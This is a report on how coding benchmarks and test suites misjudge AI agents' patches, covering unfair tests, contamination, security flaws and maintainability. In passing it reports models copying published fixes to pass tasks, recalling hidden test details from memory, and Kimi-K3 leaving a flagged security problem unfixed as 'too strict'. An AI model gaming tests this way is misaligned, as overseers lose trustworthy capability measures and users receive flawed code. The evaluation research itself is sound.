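The studies also differ in their patches and samples. UTBoost's 92 failures out of 584 come from tasks the researchers had selected for their weak tests, and PatchDiff's 22 errors out of 77 come from patches already under suspicion, so neither fraction applies to passing patches in general. The GenProg figures describe a different technology. Wu and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of patch checking in November 2026 and, for reasons like these, chose not to combine the results into an overall rate.

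The audits also apply different standards of correctness. In one SWE-ABS task, Django must pass a database password to another program as text. The reference patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agent patches did not, and they failed when a new test supplied a number. Yu and colleagues count all 25 as wrong. But the only change requested in the original issue was to how Django passes the password on, and a team whose passwords are always text would never notice the difference.

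Expert judgment doesn't remove the uncertainty. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 repair patches, with five assessing each one. All five agreed on only 118. In another study, generated tests found differences from the reference patches in 16 of 257 Java patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct. Ten of those patches were wrong, and six were false alarms. Such a difference is a good reason to recheck a patch, but somebody still has to decide what the program should do.

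### Whether better models leave fewer wrong passes

Comparing models within one audit avoids most of these difficulties, because the tasks and the standard stay the same. Yu and colleagues list scores for a range of models that worked with the same minimal tools. Their scores allow a rough estimate of f, the chance that a wrong patch passes the original tests, if the strengthened suite is taken as the truth:

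| Model | Passed the original tests (of 500) | Passed the stronger tests | Share of passes overturned | Estimated f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 116 | 84 | 28% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 325 | 243 | 25% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 372 | 290 | 22% | 39% |

Under the stronger tests, Claude Opus 4.5 failed to solve 210 of the 500 tasks. The original tests had accepted its patch on 82 of those, so its f is 39%. The original tests caught more than nine in ten of GPT-4o's failures, but only about six in ten of Opus 4.5's. If f had stayed at GPT-4o's level, only about 5% of Opus 4.5's passes would have been wrong. The actual share was 22%, not far below GPT-4o's 28%, although Opus 4.5 solved more than three times as many tasks. This is what one would expect if better models mainly stop making the mistakes that tests catch easily.

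The estimate ignores any correct patches that the original tests rejected, and over-strict new tests would inflate it. Even if half of the overturned passes were correct, though, the contrast would remain large, with f at about 24% for Opus 4.5 and 4% for GPT-4o. The problem persists in newer models. *SWE-Proof*, a separate audit, overturned 26.8% of the passing patches from Claude Opus 4.8.

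## Tests that check something other than what was asked

Adding inputs does not help when a test checks for the wrong thing. In one SWE-bench task, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reports that a function accepts an option called `copy` but ignores it. The project's developers decided to phase the option out, and wrote a test that uses it and checks for a warning with specific wording, including the version in which support will end. They settled on that wording while discussing the pull request (a proposed change that other developers review before it joins the project). As OpenAI pointed out when it launched SWE-bench Verified, the agent never sees that discussion. An agent that chooses the obvious fix, making `copy` work, fails the test.

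### How one developer's choices become requirements

A developer who writes a test for her own fix has already named its functions, worded its error messages and decided what it returns in unusual cases. Some of those choices end up in the test. This does little harm when the test checks her own fix, but when a benchmark uses it to grade someone else's, a correct fix can fail because it made different choices.

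SWE-bench's task descriptions leave out much of what the developer who wrote the original fix knew, including later comments on the issue, the code review, and any other issues that the same pull request closed. A requirement that the developers agreed on in those places appears only in the hidden tests.

Tests in the original SWE-bench often checked something other than what the task asked for. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three people on each. They flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. One objection out of three was enough to flag a task, so these figures are probably too high. OpenAI drew SWE-bench Verified from the tasks that nobody had flagged.

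### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI still found material flaws in at least 82 (59.4%) of the 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. In 18.8%, they checked functions that the description never mentioned, and another 5.1% had other problems.

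One of the overly strict tests belongs to pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of a program's classes. In the issue, a user complains that the diagrams ignore type hints, which are programmers' notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The user wants the diagram to show `a : String`. The developer who fixed this put part of the new code in a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, and the test file begins by importing that function. If an agent calls its function something else, or needs no separate function, Python stops with an import error before running any test in the file, so the patch fails even if its diagrams are correct.

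Tests can also cover more than the task description, as in a task from SymPy. The function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder when divided by p. A user noticed that when the remainder is 0, the function failed to return 0 as a solution. The pull request that fixed this also closed two other issues and extended the function to divisors that are not prime. The task description covers only the missing zero, but the tests cover all three issues. OpenAI saw models fix what was described and then fail on the rest.

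The 59.4% applies to tasks that a strong model kept failing. Tasks with unfair tests are very likely to be in that group, so the figure is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, 362 of which OpenAI did not audit.

### How common the fault is across a whole benchmark

Two reviews have covered all 500 tasks. Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, compared each issue with its pull request by hand and found a mismatch in 13.6% of tasks. Of the 34 tasks that none of 131 agents had solved, 14 (41%) had a mismatch, compared with 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 agents had solved. One would expect this pattern if bad tasks were concentrated among the hard ones. The count also includes faulty pull requests, whose hidden tests may treat a bug as correct behaviour.

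Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, asked whether the tests would pass every correct solution if several competent developers each wrote one from the description, without seeing the tests or the original fix. They used two language models to assess each task, and counted a task as overspecified only if both models predicted that some reasonable solution would fail. On tasks that earlier audits had classified, this method flagged 89% of the overspecified ones and 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In one flagged task, a date field in Django crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the repaired code to return the text "0-0-0". A fix that returns the values the user typed, as the field already does with other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

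To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the suspect requirements, then regraded leading agents' patches that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour. Of these 2,186 patches, 61% now passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so they also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks passed. The difference supports the flags, but a patch that passes a looser test may still be wrong in the part the test no longer checks, and the model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges. The estimate that each leading agent would gain 33 to 60 tasks is therefore an upper limit.

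These gains do not cancel out the passes that Yu and colleagues overturned with stronger tests, because the two errors mostly affect different tasks. An agent's score can be too high on some tasks and too low on others. A score that is too low can also be unsafe. OpenAI uses coding benchmarks in its Preparedness Framework, its process for judging whether a model has dangerous abilities, and a test that rejects correct work makes the model look less capable than it is.

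### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a Scale AI benchmark with longer tasks and fuller descriptions. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it too, and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which went through two reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers examined each task, and 249 (34.1%) were judged broken. OpenAI summarizes the share as about 30%. Neither review examined the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, so some of those may also be broken.

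Most of the faults were of four types:

- *Overly strict tests* enforce details of the implementation that the description does not specify.
- *Underspecified prompts* omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- *Misleading prompts* point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.
- *Low-coverage tests* check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work passes.

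A prompt can be misleading because of a single character. In one task, the description of a table of contents specifies one space at the start of an entry, but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly fails. In another task, the test requires the original developer's mistake. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a project in which the developer accidentally programmed an operator for "is not one of" to mean "is one of". The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the operator should return true, but the test accepts only false.

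The agents and the engineers disagreed most about low-coverage tests. The engineers named these as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the agents in only 4.1% (about 30). OpenAI takes this as a sign that the agent review was conservative and missed some overlapping faults. The LessWrong post gives the engineers some support, since its Claude audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks found that lenient tests were the most common problem. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. Strict tests may be easier to notice because they leave a failed patch to investigate, whereas a false pass looks like a success.

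*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that Scale AI has since repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. About half of those had defects in the grading software or the test environment, and many repairs were small, so 480 is not a count of wrong verdicts. In 141 tasks, the main defect was a requirement missing from the description. The engineers left the tests unchanged and added the requirement to the description, unless doing so would have given away the solution. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, then had to solve the task from the new description.

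In one task, agents had to list the applications installed on a Mac and were told to use the directory's name if an application's own name was unreadable. Agents reported `Sample.app`, but the test accepted only `Sample`, and no agent had ever solved the task. After the engineers added an instruction to remove the `.app` ending, all five systems they tried solved it. The best agent solves 99.4% of the tasks on the revised benchmark. Some of that improvement comes from newer models and the removal of 89 tasks, but many of the earlier failures clearly had little to do with programming ability.

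Writing descriptions from scratch does not fully solve the problem. The DeepSWE benchmark uses task descriptions that its creators wrote and reviewed themselves, but *TestJack* (2026) found 29 of the 113 underspecified.

### Passing from memory

Some models pass tests that seem impossible to pass from the description alone. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 Verified tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new Django parameter, `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model wrote that `edit_only` had appeared in Django "around 4.1 or 4.2", that the codebase might predate it, and that it would add the parameter because "Hidden tests will check new behavior." Django's code and release notes are public and were evidently in the model's training data.

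Contamination means that the tasks or their solutions are in the data a model learned from. On an overly strict test, contamination can reverse the meaning of the result, because a model that works from the description fails while one that remembers the original fix passes. According to Aggarwal and Hu, an agent that passes such a test has guessed the detail missing from the description, inferred it from the codebase or recalled it. Only inference from the codebase is a skill that would carry over to a new project.

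To see how widespread contamination is, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced details of some original fixes. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini reproduced the task's description and the exact change. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) found that, before seeing any files, every model tested could recall something specific about more than 65% of Verified tasks, and lines of the fix or details of the tests for more than 18%.

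A model may remember a task without needing the memory to solve it, so the effect on scores is harder to measure. When *BenchChecker* (2026) excluded the tasks it classed as contaminated, the ten leading agents on Verified lost at most 11.8% of their scores. They all lost more than 20% on tasks that would take a developer one to four hours, though there are at most 45 of these. *SWE Atlas* (2026) gives some contrary evidence from a different benchmark, where passing solutions to refactoring and test-writing tasks shared little text with the human ones, so the agents had not recited them. But comparing whole patches would miss a model that remembered one decisive name, like `edit_only`, and wrote everything else itself.

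Agents can also look the answer up. Early versions of SWE-Bench Pro gave them the project's full history of code changes, including the fix they were supposed to write. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the startup Datacurve found some models copying that fix, often enough to account for a noticeable share of their passes. Datacurve was promoting a rival benchmark, but others saw the same thing. The testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 for this reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Dan and colleagues describe a model that copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them. The model could do about two thirds of these tasks without copying, a share nobody could have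 worked out from the original passes.

A copied or remembered fix may be good code, and a user who wants a known bug repaired might be happy with it. But a benchmark score that relies on such fixes doesn't show how well an agent will do on new work, such as problems in a company's private codebase that nobody has published solutions to.

### What false rejections reward

Using the same tests in training causes a different problem. Suppose the shop owner asks for the discount function to show a clear error message when a clerk enters more than 100 per cent, and the hidden test passes only the exact words "Discount too large". Of 100 attempts, five happen to use those words and get full reward, while 95 show some other clear message and get none. Reinforcement learning then makes whatever distinguished those five more likely, although the owner would have been equally happy with the other 95.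 Over thousands of such tasks, a model could learn to predict what the test's author had in mind instead of following the request.

Some of that may be useful. Good developers also study a project's habits and follow them, so a test that rewards this is not unfair. The harm comes from tests that require details nobody could infer, because a model can then earn the reward only through luck or memory. Wang, Xu and He warn that training sets built like SWE-bench can teach models to write incomplete, unrelated or defective patches. Their argument is plausible given how training works, but they did not measure the size of the effect.

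In ordinary use, an agent can usually read the project's tests, so it has less to guess, and benchmark rates of false rejection do not carry over directly. But tests can still conflict with the request, especially when the request is to change behavior they check. Suppose the shop's suite contains the assertion that expects a price of minus 40 dollars, and the owner asks for prices never to fall below zero. An agent told to keep working until everything passes can satisfy the suite by leaving the negative price in place. To do what the owner asked, it has to change the test or report the conflict, and somebody must then decide whether the test or the new code is wrong. An owner who planned to look only at the final verdict now has to read the test, so the false rejection uses up some of the time that delegation was meant to save. A formal specification that misstates the owner's intent creates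 the same problem.

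## Security flaws in code that passes its functional tests

Even a test that matches the request exactly can leave out something the owner needs, because people who ask for a feature rarely mention security. Suppose the shop wants its suppliers to upload product documents in a ZIP archive. The obvious tests upload an ordinary archive and check that every document arrives intact. An archive stores a name for each file, and the simplest importer saves each file under that name, which works for any archive made by a normal program. But somebody can build an archive by hand and give a file a name that leads out of the upload folder, and the importer will then write the file there, perhaps over part of the website. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses an importer like this to explain why functional tests, which check that a program does what people asked for, can't catch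 such flaws.

A functional test shows that one permitted use works, but the importer is secure only if no archive that anyone could construct can do harm. Random testing hardly helps to establish that. For ordinary reliability, it might be acceptable if a dangerous name turned up by chance in one upload in a billion, but an attacker who finds one can use it every time.

Developers can write security tests too. Such a test carries out a known attack on the program and passes if the attack fails, but someone has to think of the attack first.

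### Grading function and security separately

Several benchmarks now run two test suites on each program, one for the requested behaviour and one for attacks. Two of them, BaxBench and SUSVIBES, date from 2025. In BaxBench, models write the server side of a web application from a description, and the benchmark then runs real attacks on the result. SUSVIBES gives agents programming tasks in existing projects, based on 186 past security fixes in Python code.

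The Last Secure Code Benchmark, from October 2026, covers seven programming languages and a wider range of weaknesses. Its 150 scenarios all come from real software that once contained a vulnerability. Of these, 115 are in public catalogues, and five security experts built the other 35 from flaws in their own companies' Java code. Each scenario becomes a task in four steps:

1. The researchers remove the code that held the vulnerability. They do this at three sizes (the affected functions, the affected files, or a large part of the project), which gives 450 tasks.
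2. A specification describes what the missing code must do and never mentions security. Every clause has to be true of both the vulnerable version and the repaired one, so the text neither demands the flaw nor hints at the defence.
3. An agent writes the code. It can build and run the project, but it has no internet access and can't see the tests.
4. Two hidden suites grade the result. The median task has 11 functional tests and 5 security tests, which attack the running program.

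The vulnerable version had to pass the functional suite and fail the security suite, while the repaired version had to pass both. The experts rewrote the tests for all the public cases. Many of the security tests had only searched the source code for certain words, so an agent could have passed them by adding a comment. The researchers also pasted the repair into the vulnerable code as comments, which don't affect how it runs, and dropped any task if the result passed its security suite.

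| Model | Passed the functional suite | Passed both suites | Share of functional passes that were vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 76% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 82% |

Claude Fable 5 passed the functional suite on 410 of the 450 tasks, and 297 of those programs were open to attack. A user could not have identified them from the functional results. Fable 5's code withstood the attacks in 25.3% of all tasks, and in 27.6% of the tasks where it passed the functional suite. In the earlier formula, a functional pass multiplied the odds that the code was secure by about 1.1. Part of that small increase may come from programs that never ran, since those fail both suites.

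*DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on quite different tasks. It gave models 307 short programming tasks described in plain language, each with functional and security tests. GPT-5, the strongest model tested directly, passed all the security tests on 34.5% of the tasks when it wrote in Python. Among its programs that passed all the functional tests, about 38% also passed all the security tests. A small language model judges the security tests, with precision and recall of about 90% against human labels. Individual verdicts can therefore be wrong, but errors of that size would not hide a strong link between passing the functional tests and passing the security tests.

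The 25.1% is not an estimate of how much agent-written code is secure overall, because every task in the Last Secure Code Benchmark includes a place where someone once made a serious mistake. Wu, Ge and colleagues also ranked the public cases by the size of the fix and of the project, took the hardest ones in each language, and gave priority to severe kinds of weakness. Much of the code people ask agents to write gives an attacker far less to exploit, and some of it, such as a function that formats dates for a report, may pose no security risk.

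Two other features of the benchmark affect the figure in opposite directions. Each security suite tests for the weakness that the project once had, so a program can pass it and still contain a different one. The agents also sometimes reproduced a project's original code from memory, including its flaw, which couldn't happen if they were writing something new. When the experts reviewed 20 failures by each model, they found the most word-for-word copies in Fable 5's work.

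### Which defences the agents leave out

The agents did best on memory safety, which includes never reading past the end of a list, where 34% of attempts passed both suites. They did worst on information exposure, the release of data that should stay private, where fewer than 1% passed both. For 252 of the 450 tasks, no agent produced code that was both working and secure.

Wu, Ge and colleagues explain the pattern by whether a programmer could see the need for the defence in the code itself. Checking that a list isn't empty before using its first item is part of writing a careful loop, and a good agent does it unasked. But a function doesn't show which data a response may reveal or which files a user may read. Those are policies, and the specification didn't state them. In one task, a server fetches a file that the user specifies. The human fix adds one check that the file is in the folder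 meant for such files. None of the six agents added this check, and GPT-5.6-Sol's version passed all 12 functional tests but failed all 11 security tests.

Careful work does little for security if it focuses only on function. In another task, Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a service that imports settings from an archive. It wrote its own tests, found that the service reported success on a corrupt archive, fixed that, and submitted the work once all 33 of its checks passed. The code then passed all 14 hidden functional tests and failed all four security tests. Kimi-K3 had read the uploaded text with a library's default settings, which give the file too much control over the program. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's restricted mode, which passes the same functional tests. None of Kimi-K3's 33 checks involved a hostile file, so an instruction to keep working until every check passed would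 have changed nothing. In other failures, Kimi-K3's tests did reveal a security problem, but it left the problem unfixed because it considered the test too strict.

Sometimes code has a defence that doesn't cover enough. Patir and colleagues examined ten programs that had failed to control their input properly. Nine contained a guard, such as a length limit or a list of forbidden values, that looked reasonable but did not stop the attack. A hurried reviewer might well find such code more reassuring than code with no check.

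An agent that gets a defence right once may not do so the next time. Fable 5 secured all three versions of a task, which ranged from single functions to a large part of the project, in only 18 of the 150 scenarios. Larger assignments lowered every model's functional pass rate but did not generally make the code less secure. GPT-5.6-Sol passed both test suites on 20.0% of the tasks that asked for functions and 30.7% of those that asked for a large part of the project. One possible reason is that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to follow the surrounding structure, which was written around the vulnerable version.

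### Where the two goals conflict

Code can also fail functional tests because it is secure. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, tested models on the same tasks with and without a list of security requirements that a tool had selected for each task. With the list, the number of programs that passed every security test on 59 DualGauge tasks rose from 26 to 46, while the number that passed every functional test fell from 25 to 20. On 28 BaxBench scenarios, functional passes fell from 26 to 21.

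Six of the BaxBench programs failed their functional tests only when the model had the requirements. Two contained ordinary mistakes, and the other four were stricter than the tests allowed. One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test registered a user with a five-character password. Another refused to start because the benchmark's secret key was too short. These four are false rejections, like those caused by hidden wording or function names, but here the easiest way to pass is to remove a protection. A training reward based on such a suite would favour the less secure program, though some researchers now add security tests to the reward.

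The study is small, with one attempt per task, and Farinha tested a tool he had designed and decided alone why each program had failed. The number of programs that passed both kinds of test rose from 12 to 18 of 59 in one experiment and from 17 to 18 of 28 in the other, but neither increase is statistically significant. Owners also don't always want stricter code, because a program that refuses unfamiliar requests may turn away legitimate customers. It is therefore uncertain how often the conflict arises, but it can arise, because a program that requires eight characters cannot pass a test that registers with five.

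There is weaker evidence that writing code to pass tests can itself introduce flaws. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Code*, had 15 models write four kinds of network software and then attacked the programs. When MiniMax-2.5 wrote a program that forwards web requests, the attacks succeeded 25% of the time if the model had no tests to run and 42% if it had functional tests. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent can introduce a new weakness in the code it changes to pass the tests.

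However, each condition had only 12 attempts (four attacks on each of three programs), and the increase from three successes to five could easily be chance. Every program written with the tests also passed them the first time the researchers ran the suite, so if MiniMax-2.5 made harmful repairs, it did so earlier, while running the tests itself. The median model's attack success rate on this kind of program was zero with or without tests.

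The same study has a clearer example of false assurance from passing tests. Kimi-2.6 wrote three programs to reassemble data that had arrived in fragments, and all three passed every test the model had been given. Of the 25 attacks on them that had a clear result, 22 succeeded. The programs only sorted and joined the fragments, although the instructions already included a rule about overlapping fragments. When the model also received a full security specification, it wrote a check for overlaps, and only 2 of 27 attacks succeeded.

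### Asking for secure code

If the flaws arise because requests don't mention security, asking for secure code might reduce them. Wu, Ge and colleagues reran all 450 tasks with four of the models, adding one sentence that asked for a secure implementation free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Passed both suites without the reminder | Passed both suites with the reminder | Share of functional passes still vulnerable |
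|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | 47% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | 56% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | 73% |

For three of the four models, this is a large gain for very little effort, and functional pass rates changed by only a few points. The gain suggests that many of the original failures were not due to a lack of ability. Such a reminder is worth including when asking an agent for code that strangers will be able to reach. Even with it, nearly half of the GPT-5.6-Sol solutions that passed the functional tests were still open to attack. The reminder made almost no difference to weaknesses that depend on unstated policies, such as which data to withhold.

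A prompt can give the model more information by naming specific security weaknesses. One version of BaxBench's prompt lists the weaknesses its tests look for. Farinha cites published figures in which this version raised Claude Opus 4.5's rate of correct and secure programs from 56.1% to 68.6%. The BaxBench paper calls the prompt unrealistic, since a developer would have to foresee every weakness the tests check. Farinha's tool had no information about what the tests would check, yet its results were similar. With the tool, 18 of 21 functionally correct programs resisted every attack, compared with 23 of 27 under the prompt that names the weaknesses and 17 of 26 with no security instructions. With so few tasks, though, the comparison could have missed a real difference between the tool and the prompt that names the weaknesses.

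Li and colleagues compared the security checks that 14 models listed when asked with the ones they included in their code. The models had to write a resolver, the software that looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. Attackers can send a resolver forged answers. One established defence is to randomly vary the capitalisation of each query and reject any reply that doesn't match it. When asked which security checks a resolver needs, 13 of the 14 models listed this one, but none of the 42 programs they wrote included it, and the attack it guards against succeeded every time.

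The researchers then added a paragraph requiring the check to the specification and had the models write their programs again. This time the attack succeeded against 13 of 38 programs. Another attack, which exploits a rule already in the specification, succeeded 24% of the time both before and after the change. The models could evidently implement the defence but had not done so until the specification required it, and the new paragraph improved only the defence it described.

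This limits how much safer a better request can make delegation. An expert who lists the right defences will probably get most of them. The shop owner can write a general reminder, which helps, but she doesn't know to mention the file names inside an archive. If she hires someone to write the security requirements, or to inspect the finished code for flaws the requirements don't cover, that person's time counts as part of verification, however quickly the test suite runs.

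### Patching known vulnerabilities

When an agent is asked to repair a known vulnerability, the request is explicitly about security, and a recorded attack can often serve as a test. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports how GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 performed on this task. 1Password sells security software and used the study to launch a research unit, so it stood to gain from a striking result.

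Its researchers chose six recently disclosed vulnerabilities, in software such as Linux and Chrome, whose repair required changes in several places. They varied the instructions, some of which deliberately contained wrong information about the cause or the remedy, and collected 6,480 patches. After excluding 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked for the published fix, they classified the other 6,080:

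- 26.0% removed the vulnerability and left the program's other behaviour alone.
- 20.1% removed it but changed something unrelated, for example by rejecting valid input along with the malicious kind.
- 53.9% left the vulnerability in place, added a new one, or both.

More than a third of the patches in the first two groups were also fragile, because they blocked the route to the dangerous operation but left the operation itself in place. One of the six flaws was in Spring AI, a library for building AI applications, where text from a user could reach a component that might run it as code. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the text, which can stop the recorded attack but perhaps not a variation on it. A sound fix replaces the component with a restricted one. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, the full research paper by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet,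 describes "fragile guard code that satisfied tests" as a common failure. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) also reports that patches can stop a crash without fixing the bug, and that benchmark scores often don't reflect the difference.

The study has drawn heavy criticism, some of it justified. According to a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, summarised in Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to run tests, and the models used only their default level of reasoning. Trail of Bits also found that 86% of 3,067 patches blocked the attack the models had been given. The firm had interests of its own, as it was a partner of OpenAI and had previously employed the 1Password authors, which Hussain (2026) notes in *FLAWED's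 Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*. 1Password has since accepted that its constraints may have limited what the tools could do.

Trail of Bits' 86% is consistent with 1Password's finding that 46% of patches removed the vulnerability. 1Password required a patch to close every known way of exploiting the flaw, whereas Trail of Bits checked whether one recorded attack still worked. A team that tests a security patch by replaying the attack from the original report is using the weaker standard. The two figures cover different sets of patches, so the gap between them does not measure how often replaying an attack gives a misleading result.

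The grading is also in doubt. *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a post on the blog flyingpenguin, is openly hostile but cites specific passages of the research paper. It points out that the two models under test also graded the patches, and that their verdicts matched the researchers' in only 65.9% of the cases compared. For the Linux flaw, the official fix used as the answer key contained a bug, which 248 patches reproduced. The graders caught it in 24 of them.

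Those missed bugs made the patches look better than they were, and the misleading prompts made the models look worse, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. 1Password reports a 31% success rate with correct guidance, while flyingpenguin quotes 65.0% from the full paper. Both give about 15% for wrong guidance, so a confident wrong diagnosis seems to make a bad patch more likely.

An attempt cost between two and three dollars, including automated validation but not the work of confirming that the patch closes the vulnerability completely and breaks nothing else. In a passage that Wheeler quotes, the 1Password researchers argue that confirming this often requires at least as much understanding as writing a good patch. Delegating complex security repairs may therefore save an expert very little time, even though the agent finishes quickly and the recorded attack no longer works.

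### Would people do better?

None of these results shows that human programmers write safer code. The Last Secure Code Benchmark takes its vulnerabilities from existing software, so human developers had failed in every scenario before an agent tried it. The researchers selected the cases for those failures, so the benchmark doesn't show that people do worse than agents either. The 1Password study has no human comparison. flyingpenguin points out that the Linux maintainers' first repair was faulty, as was one by the maintainers of freenginx, a web server, but these two cases attracted attention because something went wrong, so they can't establish how often human repairs fail.

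*Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (2025) directly compares fixes written by AI and by human developers. On issues from SWE-bench, Llama 3.3 introduced nearly nine times as many new vulnerabilities as the developers who originally fixed those issues. But Llama 3.3 is several generations old and worked without an agent's tools, so the ratio may be very different now. Farinha mentions an earlier experiment in which developers who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those who did not, and were more confident that it was secure. To get a current comparison, researchers would have to give professional developers the same specifications the agents received, with no mention of security, and run the same hidden attacks on their code.

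## Code that passes but is hard to accept and maintain

An agent can paste the discount formula into six pages of a shop's website, instead of writing one shared function, and still pass every test. If the owner decides a year later that no discount may exceed 50%, a developer has to change all six copies. If the developer misses one, some customers still get 80% off.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) uses the definition of maintainability from the international standard ISO 25010: how effectively and efficiently people can modify a product to improve it, correct it or adapt it to new needs. In practice, this means how many hours later changes take and how many new mistakes they introduce. Programmers use the term technical debt for shortcuts that save time now but make later changes harder. Running a test suite once on today's code can't measure that difficulty, because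 a website with six copies of the discount rule behaves the same as one with a single shared function until somebody changes the code. The difficulty also depends on which changes are needed, so the six copies do little harm if the discount rule never changes.

Researchers therefore need evidence beyond test results. They can ask experienced developers to judge the code, calculate statistics such as function length, or have someone make the next change and see how difficult it is. Making the change is the most direct method, but it is slow and covers only the changes the researchers chose.

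### What maintainers reject

When maintainers, the developers who decide which changes enter a project, review a pull request, they judge how much work the change will create later. In an experiment published in March 2026, four maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. Two of the maintainers worked on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The patches came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human reference patches, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. They had to accept each patch or request changes, as they would in their own project, except that they could not penalise a patch for not including tests.

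The reviewers accepted only 68% of the reference patches, although the projects had already merged all of them. A rejection therefore doesn't prove that a patch is bad, since reviewers differ and standards change. To allow for this, the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68.

Suppose a model's patches pass the tests on 56% of tasks and maintainers accept them on 21%, counting any patch that fails the tests as refused. The raw gap is 35 points. But maintainers would accept human patches on only 68% of tasks, so the model reaches 21/68, or 31%, of the human level. Human patches always pass the tests, so the 56% needs no adjustment, and the adjusted gap is 25 points. The study's average gap was 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

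The adjustment is rough. With only 47 reference patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 80%, which would put the gap in the example between 18 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some human patches as code already in their project, which would raise the 68% and exaggerate the gap.

For each refusal, the maintainers gave one of three main reasons: the patch did not properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The first two include functional errors that extra tests can reveal, so not every refusal was about maintainability. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the issue. With Claude Opus 4, acceptance hardly rose, but many tasks moved from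 failing the tests to being refused only for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

Many of the rejected patches needed more than finishing touches. The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to something they would merge. Even when the researchers counted every patch that was at least 80% of the way there, the models' scores were only about half their test scores.

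The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a patch for only one task. This sample is too small to contradict the higher rates of unfair tests that audits of the whole benchmark have found.

There is only weak evidence that the gap between test scores and acceptance is growing. Acceptance rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference could be chance. Among models that were the best at their release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the gap narrowed.

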